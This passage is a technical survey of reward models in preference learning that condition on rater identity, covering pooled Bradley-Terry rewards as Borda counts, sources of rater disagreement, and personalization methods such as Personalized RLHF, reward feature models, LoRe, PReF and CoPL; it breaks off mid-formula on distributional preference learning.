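# Reward models conditioned on rater identity in preference learning

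## How a reward is learned from raters who disagree

Preference learning is the stage of training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. Developers show people a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

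Raters, the people who make the choices (many papers call them annotators, labelers or users), often disagree. One wants a long explanation and another a short one, while a third misses an error that the other two notice. Standard training pools their choices and drops the information about who made which. Rater-conditioned reward models keep that information by taking some representation of the rater as an input, along with the prompt and the response, so the predicted score can differ between raters. Developers can use such a model to serve each person according to their own preferences. They can also try to use it to remove what is peculiar to each rater and keep what the raters have in common.

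### From labels to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

The reward is learned from labels, each of which records a prompt x, the response w that the rater preferred, and the rejected response l. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a simple example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rater asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer.

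A reward model turns such labels into numbers. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the reward of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952, links these rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning.

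Training then looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means maximising the log-likelihood

Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ)),

where i runs over the labels. The formula has an index for the label and none for the rater. If two people with opposite wishes label the same pair, their labels enter the sum exactly as if one person had changed their mind. As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula amounts to an assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism. The result of fitting it is a pooled reward, a single reward for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, class the rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but is not an input to the model.

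The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that produces the responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the average of

r(x, y) − τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π₀ is the same probability before this training began, and τ sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this recipe to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries managed 43%. Errors in the reward carry over into the policy, however. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that when the penalty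 is weak, even a small reward gap can move a large amount of probability from one response to another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The solution to the objective above is a policy π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so developers can put the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and train the policy on the labels in one step. DPO has no index for the rater either.

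### Data that record who chose

Testing a rater-conditioned reward requires data that show which labels came from the same person. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, notes that few datasets have the necessary features. The main ones differ in ways that affect how results should be interpreted.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants wrote their own prompts, many of them about personal values or controversial subjects, and scored the responses from 1 to 100. Each score carries a pseudonymous rater ID that links to a survey of the person's background and stated preferences. Researchers form preference pairs by comparing scores for responses to the same message. Each rater had only about five conversations, and because everyone wrote their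 own prompts, two raters hardly ever judged the same pair. Differences between raters' labels are therefore partly due to differences in what they were judging.

Unlike PRISM, MultiPref has several raters judge the same pair, with four for each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a pool of 227 raters, with two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) and two ordinary crowdworkers on every pair. The average is about 184 labels per rater, but the labels are spread unevenly. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) split the data by date and kept only the 80 raters with at least 50 labels in the earlier part and 10 in the later part.

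Stiennon and colleagues collected the Reddit TL;DR dataset, a set of 64,832 comparisons between short summaries, from raters they trained and supervised closely. Most pairs have a single label, though 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced the synthetic dataset UltraFeedback-P in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They built it from an older dataset that scores responses on four attributes, including helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user prefers whichever response scores higher on one attribute. One version has two users (helpfulness and honesty), and another has four, one per attribute. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agree. In the two-user version, the users disagree on every remaining pair, so a pooled reward can hardly be right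 more than half the time, and theirs was right 49.8% of the time. The dataset is a fair test of whether a method can recover different preferences, but it doesn't test how a method copes with mistakes, because the simulated users never lose concentration or misread anything.

### Why raters disagree

Raters can simply want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for pairs on which raters chose opposite responses in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Even so, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs qualified. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes:

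| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One pair of responses answered a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and some people prefer each approach. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and that the usual practice of treating disagreement as noise is wrong.

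The study is good evidence that what raters want matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters compared with other causes of disagreement. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. Three of the researchers labelled the same samples and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6). One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to well over 100%. The researchers also left out pairs with only slight preferences, which excluded many of the cases in which raters disagree because there is little to choose between the responses.

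Raters also differ in skill and attention. On Reddit TL;DR, raters' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Using the most common label from three raters instead of a single label raised agreement from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if some of the single labels were slips. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because someone had missed a flaw that a careful rater, with enough time, attention and relevant knowledge, would have noticed. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because colleagues who discuss a case tend to converge even when neither was wrong, and these colleagues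 had drawn up the criteria together. A summary of a Reddit post also leaves less room for taste than a question about abortion does.

Habit is another source of disagreement. A rater may favor a feature by more than it adds to quality. Length is the standard example. After controlling for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters' preference for their trained summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5%, although longer summaries also cover more of the post. Raters may also favor an option because of its position on the screen, and *From Social to Individuals* (2018), which deals with crowdsourced comparisons in general, includes a term for this in its model of how people choose. Habits are hard to tell apart from real preferences because both can produce the same labels. A rater who picks the longer answer nine times in ten may value detail or may be mistaking length for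 substance. The largest category in the table above, length and level of detail, could contain a good deal of either.

Raters can also disagree because two responses are about equally good. A rater may then pick either one, and might pick the other tomorrow. About 26% of the labels in MultiPref are outright ties, and an interface without a tie option will turn such cases into arbitrary choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a forced answer from an unsure rater may reflect no preference at all. Whether a pair is a near-tie also depends on the rater. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) points out that two raters can lean the same way on a pair and still differ in how sharply they tell the responses apart. Standard DPO assumes the same sharpness for every label.

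Raters can also disagree for other reasons. For instance, raters with the same values can read an instruction such as "choose the more helpful response" differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, separates systematic variation from random variation because only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn. Wants and habits are both systematic, because knowing who the rater is helps to predict that rater's next label. Lapses and near-ties are closer to random, although how often a rater lapses can be a stable trait. A reward model that receives the rater's identity can therefore learn a habit as easily as a want, since it is trained to predict labels accurately and both help it do that.

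### The shared part and the rater-specific part

A simple equation makes it possible to state what is at stake. Write the reward of rater k as

rₖ(x, y) = s(x, y) + dₖ(x, y),

where s is the shared component, the same for every rater, and dₖ is the rater-specific component. The Bradley-Terry model then applies to each rater separately, with rₖ in place of r. Wants and habits that are peculiar to one person belong in dₖ. Unequal reliability needs something else, usually a multiplier βₖ on the reward gap, which pulls an inattentive rater's choices toward 50% without changing which response that rater favours.

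The decomposition predates RLHF for language models. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) fitted a common ranking, personal deviations from it, and a position bias. In a simulation with 500 raters and 150,494 comparisons, the method assigned personal rankings soonest to raters who differed greatly from the common ranking and had supplied many labels. A rater with unusual preferences and few labels is hard to distinguish from one whose labels are noisy.

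The equation does not determine s and the rater-specific parts dₖ uniquely, because adding any function to s and subtracting it from every dₖ leaves each rater's reward unchanged. A natural convention is to make the dₖ average to zero, so that s is the average reward across raters. Then s contains whatever the raters have in common, including their common mistakes. Suppose that three raters overvalue length by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points of reward per hundred words. In that case s overvalues length by 1 point per hundred words, and the dₖ contain only the differences of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Removing the dₖ gives all three raters the same reward, which still overvalues length.

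Conditioning on rater identity and then removing the dₖ may leave an s that is closer to what any careful rater would endorse. It may instead split one reward into many private ones, each fitted to less data and each keeping its rater's mistakes. The result should depend on the mix of causes behind the raters' judgments. Removing the dₖ ought to help where the differences between raters are mostly personal slips and quirks. Where raters want different things, s is an average that may suit none of them, and where they share a habit, s preserves it.

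### What a pooled reward learns

A pooled reward does not in general approximate s, even with unlimited data, because individual deviations do not necessarily cancel out. It ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers a given response to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof is short. Fix a prompt, and suppose there are enough comparisons to know every win rate and that each response can take any reward. Let P(y ≻ z) be the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to z. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) cannot improve the likelihood, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. Written out, this condition is

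average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z),

where the alternatives z come from whatever distribution supplied the comparisons. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises with r(y) and depends on y in no other way. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the reward implicit in a DPO policy follows the same order.

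If all raters share one reward function, this is harmless, because the Borda order and the reward order are the same. The two orders can differ when raters have different reward functions, because σ flattens out. A rater's chance of choosing a response cannot exceed 100%, however strongly they prefer it, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference barely changes the labels.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of rater and summaries of three lengths. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

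| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Chance of beating a random rival | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium has the lowest average reward. Types A and C each favour medium over short by 1 point and choose it 73% of the time, while type B favours short by 3 points and chooses medium 5% of the time. The overall chance that medium wins is therefore (σ(1) + σ(−3) + σ(1)) / 3, or about 50.3%. By symmetry, medium has the same chance of beating long. In each comparison, two mild preferences narrowly outweigh one strong preference, so the pooled reward puts medium about 0.013 above the other two, although its true average is 0.33 below them. Collecting more labels would not correct this error.

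Whether this is an error depends on what one wants from a single reward. Halpern and colleagues observe that the Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over those that divide them, which can be seen as compromise or as blandness. Several other rules for combining raters also have defenders. But standard training uses the Borda count without anyone having chosen it, and this can do harm that few would defend. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American school students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Pooled training leads the assistant to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need it.

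The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers happened to sample, even when raters' preferences stay the same. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally common types of rater and three responses. The rewards are 6, 1 and 4 for one type and 3, 9 and 4 for the other, so the second response has the highest average. If the first two responses appear equally often as alternatives and the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, the pooled ranking puts the second response on top. If the third makes up 4%, the first response overtakes it. The ranking in this example also depends on how noisy the raters are. When the three responses are sampled equally often, making every rater's choices more random reverses the order of the first two. Language models are prone to these shifts because they tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues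 explain that adding near-copies to the pool can change the rewards of other responses.

Shirali and colleagues used opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center to gauge how common such reversals might be. They estimated the rewards behind the answers to 1,519 questions, then varied how often each option appeared as an alternative. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option changed for 136. On a question about considering an electric vehicle, the option that the Borda count ranked first under even sampling was only the second or third choice of each of three political groups. The 20% does not carry over to reward models, because these are survey answers and not labels on model responses, but the result does show that real populations are divided in ways that make the ranking unstable.

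Actual reward models also depart from the theorem because they score all prompts and responses with one set of parameters. The reward for one response cannot be adjusted independently of the others, so the Borda ranking holds only approximately. Zhang and colleagues found that their pooled reward models produced about as large a reward gap on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label and not just the majority vote. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a large public reward model, gave its favoured response an average win probability of 84% on pairs with clear agreement and 76% on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Training on such a reward pushes a policy toward one side of a dispute about as strongly as toward a correct answer.

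Some methods for handling disagreement keep raters anonymous. Distributional preference learning, for example, fits a distribution of possible rewards to each response, which can identify pairs of responses that raters disagree about, but not which raters prefer which response. But Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous labels alone. They also find that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to correct part of the error in DPO.

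## Giving the reward model a rater's identity

The most direct way to use knowledge of which labels came from the same person is to keep a rater ID with every label and let the reward depend on it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible gain with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Giving everyone the same answer satisfies at most 51% of them, while a system that takes account of who is asking can satisfy everyone. More generally, let pₖ be the chance that rater k prefers the first answer, and let p be the average of pₖ over raters. Without the ID, the best possible rate of agreement with the raters' choices is the larger of p and 1 − p. With the ID, it is the average over raters of the larger of pₖ and 1 − pₖ, which is never lower.

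Designs that use a known ID differ mainly in how much of the reward model the raters share.

### From separate models to a table of embeddings

At one extreme, each rater has a separate reward model fitted only to that person's labels. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) tested this with simulated raters. The separate models needed about 25 times as many labels from a new rater to perform as well as a model with parts shared across raters. A PRISM rater has about five conversations, which provide far too few labels to fit a separate model.

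It takes fewer resources to keep one reward model and write the rater's ID into its input, for example by starting every prompt with "Rater 17". The model then has to learn from the labels what the ID implies. Digits are awkward IDs because a language model already has associations with "17", and neighbouring numbers may start out with similar representations even if the raters they identify have nothing in common.

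Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, identify the rater with a learned token instead. A language model turns every token of text into a vector before processing it. They keep a table with one vector per rater, called the rater embedding, and place that rater's vector before the vectors for the text. Training adjusts the table together with the rest of the model. Each rater has a few thousand parameters of their own, and all raters share the rest of the model, which has about six billion parameters in total.

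### Personalized RLHF and its generic embedding

The method of Li and colleagues, Personalized RLHF, also gives the table some structure. The embedding of rater k is a sum, eₖ = e₀ + oₖ, where the generic embedding e₀ is the same for everyone and the offset oₖ belongs to that rater. Let Δᵢ(e) be the reward of the preferred response in label i minus the reward of the rejected one when the model receives embedding e. If rater k supplied label i, that label adds

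−[α log σ(Δᵢ(eₖ)) + (1 − α) log σ(Δᵢ(e₀))]

to the loss, where the developers choose α between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the model predicts the label well from the rater's own embedding. The second term uses the same label but withholds the rater's identity.

The second term is the pooled likelihood. By itself, it would train e₀ to produce a pooled reward, which implies an approximate Borda ranking. But e₀ is also part of every rater's embedding, so the first term shapes it too. Li and colleagues describe e₀ as what raters have in common, such as a concern for factuality and safety. Like s, however, it also includes any mistakes they share.

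If α is 1, the second term disappears and e₀ never occurs without an offset. The labels then cannot determine e₀, for the same reason that they cannot fix s without a convention. This matters because Personalized RLHF uses e₀ alone for raters who were absent from training, which requires no labels from them but doesn't adapt to them either.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Reddit TL;DR with a reward model built from GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They trained it on 23,292 comparisons by the ten most prolific raters, then tested it on 4,921 further comparisons by the same ten people and 11,373 by other raters.

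| Reward model | Accuracy on the ten raters | Accuracy on unseen raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Own embeddings, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Own embeddings, α = 1 | 58.6% | 57.1% |

The version with α = 1 did worse than the pooled reward even on the raters whose identities it was given. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which the second term limits. A DPO version with α = 0.5 also beat its pooled counterpart, by 0.9 points on the ten raters and 1 point on the others.

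The gains are small, and with 4,921 test labels, each accuracy in the first column has a standard error of about 0.7 points. At α = 0.5, accuracy improved by about 1.5 points for both sets of raters. If the benefit came only from catering to individual tastes, accuracy should not have improved for raters who received the generic embedding. The offsets may have absorbed quirks of the ten raters and left e₀ closer to what other people choose. The two-term loss might also make training more stable, or the result could be chance. Shuffling the rater IDs before training would help distinguish these explanations.

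### Rewards built from shared features

An embedding placed in front of the text can alter the reward in any way the network allows, so it is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues mention a more restricted alternative, in which the rater's embedding serves as the last layer of the reward model. The Reward Feature Model that Barreto and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind takes this form:

rₖ(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), wₖ⟩ = φ₁(x, y)·wₖ₁ + … + φ_d(x, y)·wₖ_d

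Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the response. The weights wₖ (unrelated to w, the preferred response in a label) set how much each feature counts for rater k. One feature might come to track length, with a positive weight for raters who choose long answers and a negative weight for those who avoid them. Nobody has to name the features in advance, and raters don't need to explain their choices.

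Training has two stages. Barreto and colleagues first replace the last layer of a language model with d outputs, one per feature. They give every rater a weight vector and adjust the features and weight vectors together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. To fit a new rater, they freeze the features, calculate how the two responses' features differ in each pair the rater labeled, and find the weights that make the rater's choices most probable. This second stage is ordinary logistic regression with d unknowns. It has no misleading local optima, so it works reliably with few labels.

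Because the weights can take any size, they also absorb part of a rater's reliability. Halving all of a rater's weights has the same effect as halving the multiplier βₖ.

The model needs enough features to represent how raters differ, but Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many it can turn into a set of independent reward models again.

Their main test used simulated raters on UltraFeedback, with 60,829 training pairs. The researchers defined 13 simple properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each property. This gives 8,192 possible raters, and 500 of them served as new raters in the test. The Reward Feature Model was not given the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features. With 32 features and ten labels from each new rater, it predicted about 70% of their choices. Thirty labels were enough for it to adapt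 well, and further labels improved it only slightly.

For one baseline in this test, Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a finished pooled reward model to each new rater. This did no better than the pooled reward. The features a model learns without IDs apparently lack the information needed to tell these raters apart, so adding the IDs at the end isn't enough. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when the researchers put ten of the rater's labels into the prompt.

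These raters suit the method unusually well because each one's preferences are a weighted sum of features, and they never make mistakes. In a second experiment, public reward models served as the raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, a dataset of prompts with responses from eight language models. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of these raters disagreed with the majority. They trained the Reward Feature Model on all but one of the raters, then used 50 labels to fit it to the remaining one. It matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases. Public reward models reflect the judgments of many people, but the experiment did not test the method on individual human raters.

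### More raters or more labels per rater

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound that bears on how to collect labels. Suppose that m raters, drawn at random from the population of interest, each give n labels. Take some fixed rule for predicting choices, and measure its errors with a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the collected labels differs from the average loss over the whole population by at most

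(1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V₁ is the variance of the loss across a single rater's labels, averaged over raters. V₂ is the variance across raters of each rater's average loss. The number of labels per rater, n, divides only V₁, so collecting more labels from the same people cannot lower the bound below a level that depends on V₂. Increasing the number of raters, m, shrinks the whole expression roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

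Suppose that V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If 100 raters give 100 labels each, the bound is 0.043. If the same raters give 1,000 labels each, it only falls to 0.042. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 1,000 raters lowers it to 0.011. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when a rater is drawn separately for each label.

Developers cannot follow this exactly, because one label per person gives very little information about that person's weights. To apply the theory to new raters, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as a step inside the model, with its own labels. In practice, this suggests recruiting widely to learn the features, then collecting a few dozen labels from each person the model is meant to serve.

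The bound above also assumes that the prediction rule was fixed beforehand. For a rule learned in training, Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound, which grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable rules the model can express. A rater-conditioned model can express more rules than a pooled one. If all raters have the same preferences, this extra freedom doesn't help, and training generally requires more labels. Conditioning is worthwhile only when raters disagree enough for its benefit to outweigh the need for extra labels.

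### LoRe and PReF

Two other groups proposed the same weighted-sum reward in the spring of 2025. Both describe it in terms borrowed from recommender systems, using a table with a row for each rater, a column for each response, and a reward in every cell. If a handful of features explain all the rewards, the table has low rank, meaning it is the product of a narrow table of rater weights and a shallow table of response features. Labels for only a small part of the table may then be enough to estimate the rest.

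Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, leave a public reward model unchanged and learn a linear map from its internal representation of a response to a few basis rewards. Each rater's reward is a weighted average of these basis rewards, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For a new rater, only the weights need fitting. The loss averages over each rater's labels before summing across raters, which stops the raters with the most labels from dominating the basis.

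Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. On PersonalLLM, they simulated 1,000 raters for training and 1,000 new ones, with nine labels for each new rater. On Reddit TL;DR, they used 40 real raters, half of them new, with 100 labels for each training rater and 50 for each new one. On PRISM, they had 1,286 real raters, half of them new, with fewer than four labels each on average. Other researchers later ran LoRe on the same datasets as a baseline for their own methods. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, covered TL;DR and PRISM, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) covered PersonalLLM. The results look quite different:

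| Dataset | Pooled, original test | LoRe, original test | Pooled, re-run | LoRe, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse raters | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 60.0% | 65.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 64.4% | 63.0% |

The pooled reward scored higher in every re-run than in the original test, by almost 8 points on TL;DR. LoRe's lead shrank to half a point there and vanished on the other two datasets. Conditions differed between the tests; on PersonalLLM, for example, the reference model that both teams left untrained scored 77% in the original test and 59% in the re-run. Even so, a good part of the original lead probably came from a weak pooled baseline. The PersonalLLM result also deserves some caution because each simulated rater scores responses by blending ten public reward models with non-negative weights that add up to 1, which is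 what LoRe assumes about people.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, lets the weights take any value, so the labels don't determine a unique set of features. For any invertible matrix R, replacing the features φ with Rφ and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every reward unchanged. The researchers found that training could drift to extreme values or give different results from run to run. To stabilise it, they start from a singular value decomposition, which finds the low-rank table closest to the observed choices, and they penalise large weights.

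That starting point requires many raters to have judged the same pairs. PRISM's raters hardly ever did, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate raters and added 50 of these simulated labels per prompt. Their PRISM results are therefore largely about simulated raters.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new rater. After each answer, it finds the combination of features for which the rater's weights are least certain, then generates two responses at opposite ends of that combination. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

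The main simulated test used 84 raters, each with two traits, such as preferring concise or formal answers. With fewer than ten answers from a new rater, PReF beat the pooled reward by 10–15% on AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 then described each learned feature based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it, and one description was "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". A large weight on that feature could still reflect either what the rater wants or a habit.

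Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices were used to fit the volunteer's weights, and each of the last 15 pairs contained a personalised response and GPT-4o's default one. Volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, since the features came entirely from simulated raters. But the study did not compare these responses with ones fitted to another volunteer, so some of the advantage could come from changes that nearly everyone likes.

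Adapting to new raters can also predict their choices less accurately than the pooled reward does. In the PersonalLLM re-run, PReF predicted 94.4% of the choices of raters from the training set but only 81.1% of new raters' choices, while the pooled reward predicted 90.5% of the new raters' choices.

### When each rater has given only a few labels

An embedding table learns each rater's row mainly from that rater's own labels. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) shows how little this helps when labels are scarce. The paper simulates 10,000 raters on a version of UltraFeedback-P that, unlike the original, keeps pairs on which the raters agree. With four types of rater and 16 labels per rater, an embedding table reached 57.2% and a pooled reward reached 56.2%. With two types and eight labels per rater, the table scored slightly lower than the pooled reward.

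CoPL learns an embedding for each rater through collaborative filtering, a technique used in many recommender systems that assumes people who agreed in the past will agree again. Choi and colleagues build a network that links each rater to the responses they preferred or rejected. They then update each rater's embedding from the embeddings of the linked responses, and each response's embedding from those of its raters. After a few rounds, a rater's embedding also reflects the labels of other people who judged the same responses, and of people linked to them through other responses. Two raters can therefore end up with similar embeddings even if they never judged the same pair.

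The reward model uses the embedding to select one of eight small add-on modules, alongside a module that serves everyone. A new rater needs no training. Choi and colleagues average the embeddings of nearby raters, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences fit the new rater's labels. (Other methods train a separate network to infer the embedding.)

In the test with four types, CoPL reached 62.6% accuracy on raters from the training set and 61.6% on new ones. Replacing the network-based embeddings with a plain table lowered accuracy on the training raters to 56.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from sharing labels across raters. The network on its own predicted 90% of withheld labels on responses it already contained. Identifying a rater's type was therefore fairly easy, and most of the remaining error came from applying that rater's criterion to new text.

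Real data may be less favourable than the simulation, in which raters of the same type have identical preferences and the 160,000 labels covered fewer than 26,000 pairs, or about six labels per pair. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so they would have almost no labelled pairs in common for the network to use in predicting one rater's preferences from another's.

Cai and colleagues use meta-learning instead in their method, Meta Reward Modeling. They keep the weighted sum of shared features but look for a common starting point, w₀, from which a few labels are enough to fit each rater's weights. During training, they take one step from w₀ toward the weights that fit a tenth of a rater's labels. They then change w₀ and the features so that the adjusted weights better predict the rater's other labels.

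On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.3% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for a pooled reward that ignores rater identity. On TL;DR, with 100 labels per training rater, it reached 69.6%, compared with 67.8%. For these results, it built on a newer public reward model than most of the baselines did. With the older one, it scored 64.9% and 68.8%, which reduces the gains to 0.5 and 1 point. Accuracy on PRISM dropped to 63.1%, below that of the pooled reward, when weights were fitted to each rater's few labels without a good starting point from meta-learning.

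The method also gives more influence to raters whose labels it predicts badly. Cai and colleagues want to protect people with unusual preferences, but they acknowledge that inconsistent raters are also hard to predict. For those raters, the extra influence trains the shared features on noise. The reweighting changed overall accuracy on PRISM by at most 0.4 points. Accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM raters stayed at 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This low figure is partly due to chance, because a rater with only a few test pairs can easily land in the bottom tenth.

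### A mean and a deviation

With a weighted-sum reward, the split into a shared and a rater-specific component is easy to write down. Let w̄ be the average of the raters' weight vectors. Then

rₖ(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w̄⟩ + ⟨φ(x, y), wₖ − w̄⟩,

where the first part is s and the second is dₖ.

Suppose there are two features, accuracy and detail. Response P scores 1 on accuracy and 2 on detail, while response Q scores 2 on accuracy and 0 on detail. Three raters judge them:

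| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on detail | Reward of P | Reward of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | −1.5 | −1 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |

Rater 1's deviation from the mean is −1 on accuracy and +1.5 on detail. For rater 1, this raises P's reward from the mean of 3 to 5 and lowers Q's from the mean of 4 to 2. Without the deviations, the shared reward favours Q by 1 point.

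Suppose that, instead of rater 3, the developers had recruited a second person with rater 1's weights. The mean weights become 1.67 on both accuracy and detail. The shared reward is then 5 for P and 3.33 for Q, so it favours P. Raters 1 and 2 have the same weights as before, but rater 1's deviation shrinks to −0.67 and +0.33 because the mean is now closer to rater 1's weights.

The generic embedding e₀ and the starting point w₀ also depend on the panel, although they are not means of this kind, because training sets them for other purposes. Similarly, Barreto and colleagues point out that pooled rewards represent the intended users only if the sample of raters does. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the raters were the ten people who had labelled the most summaries. Liu and colleagues consider the central statistical problem posed by differences between raters to be whether to estimate an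 average, a subgroup's reward, a personal reward or some robust compromise. Recruiting more people from the same source makes the mean more precise but doesn't add anyone whom that source leaves out.

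## Inferring an unknown rater from a few labels

Most of the methods above keep an embedding or weight vector for each known rater and fit a new one when somebody joins. Other methods treat the rater's preferences as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model infers from whatever labels the person has given. A trained network infers these preferences in one pass, so the model needs no further training to handle a new rater with eight labels. The closest earlier method is distributional preference learning, which keeps raters anonymous.

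### A spread of rewards for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward does rank responses by their average reward under one condition. Broadly, the raters' deviations from the average must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. Problems arise when some responses divide raters more than others, so distributional preference learning estimates a spread for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean reward μ(y) and a standard deviation ν(y) for response y, and predicts

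P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(ν(A)² + ν(B)²)),

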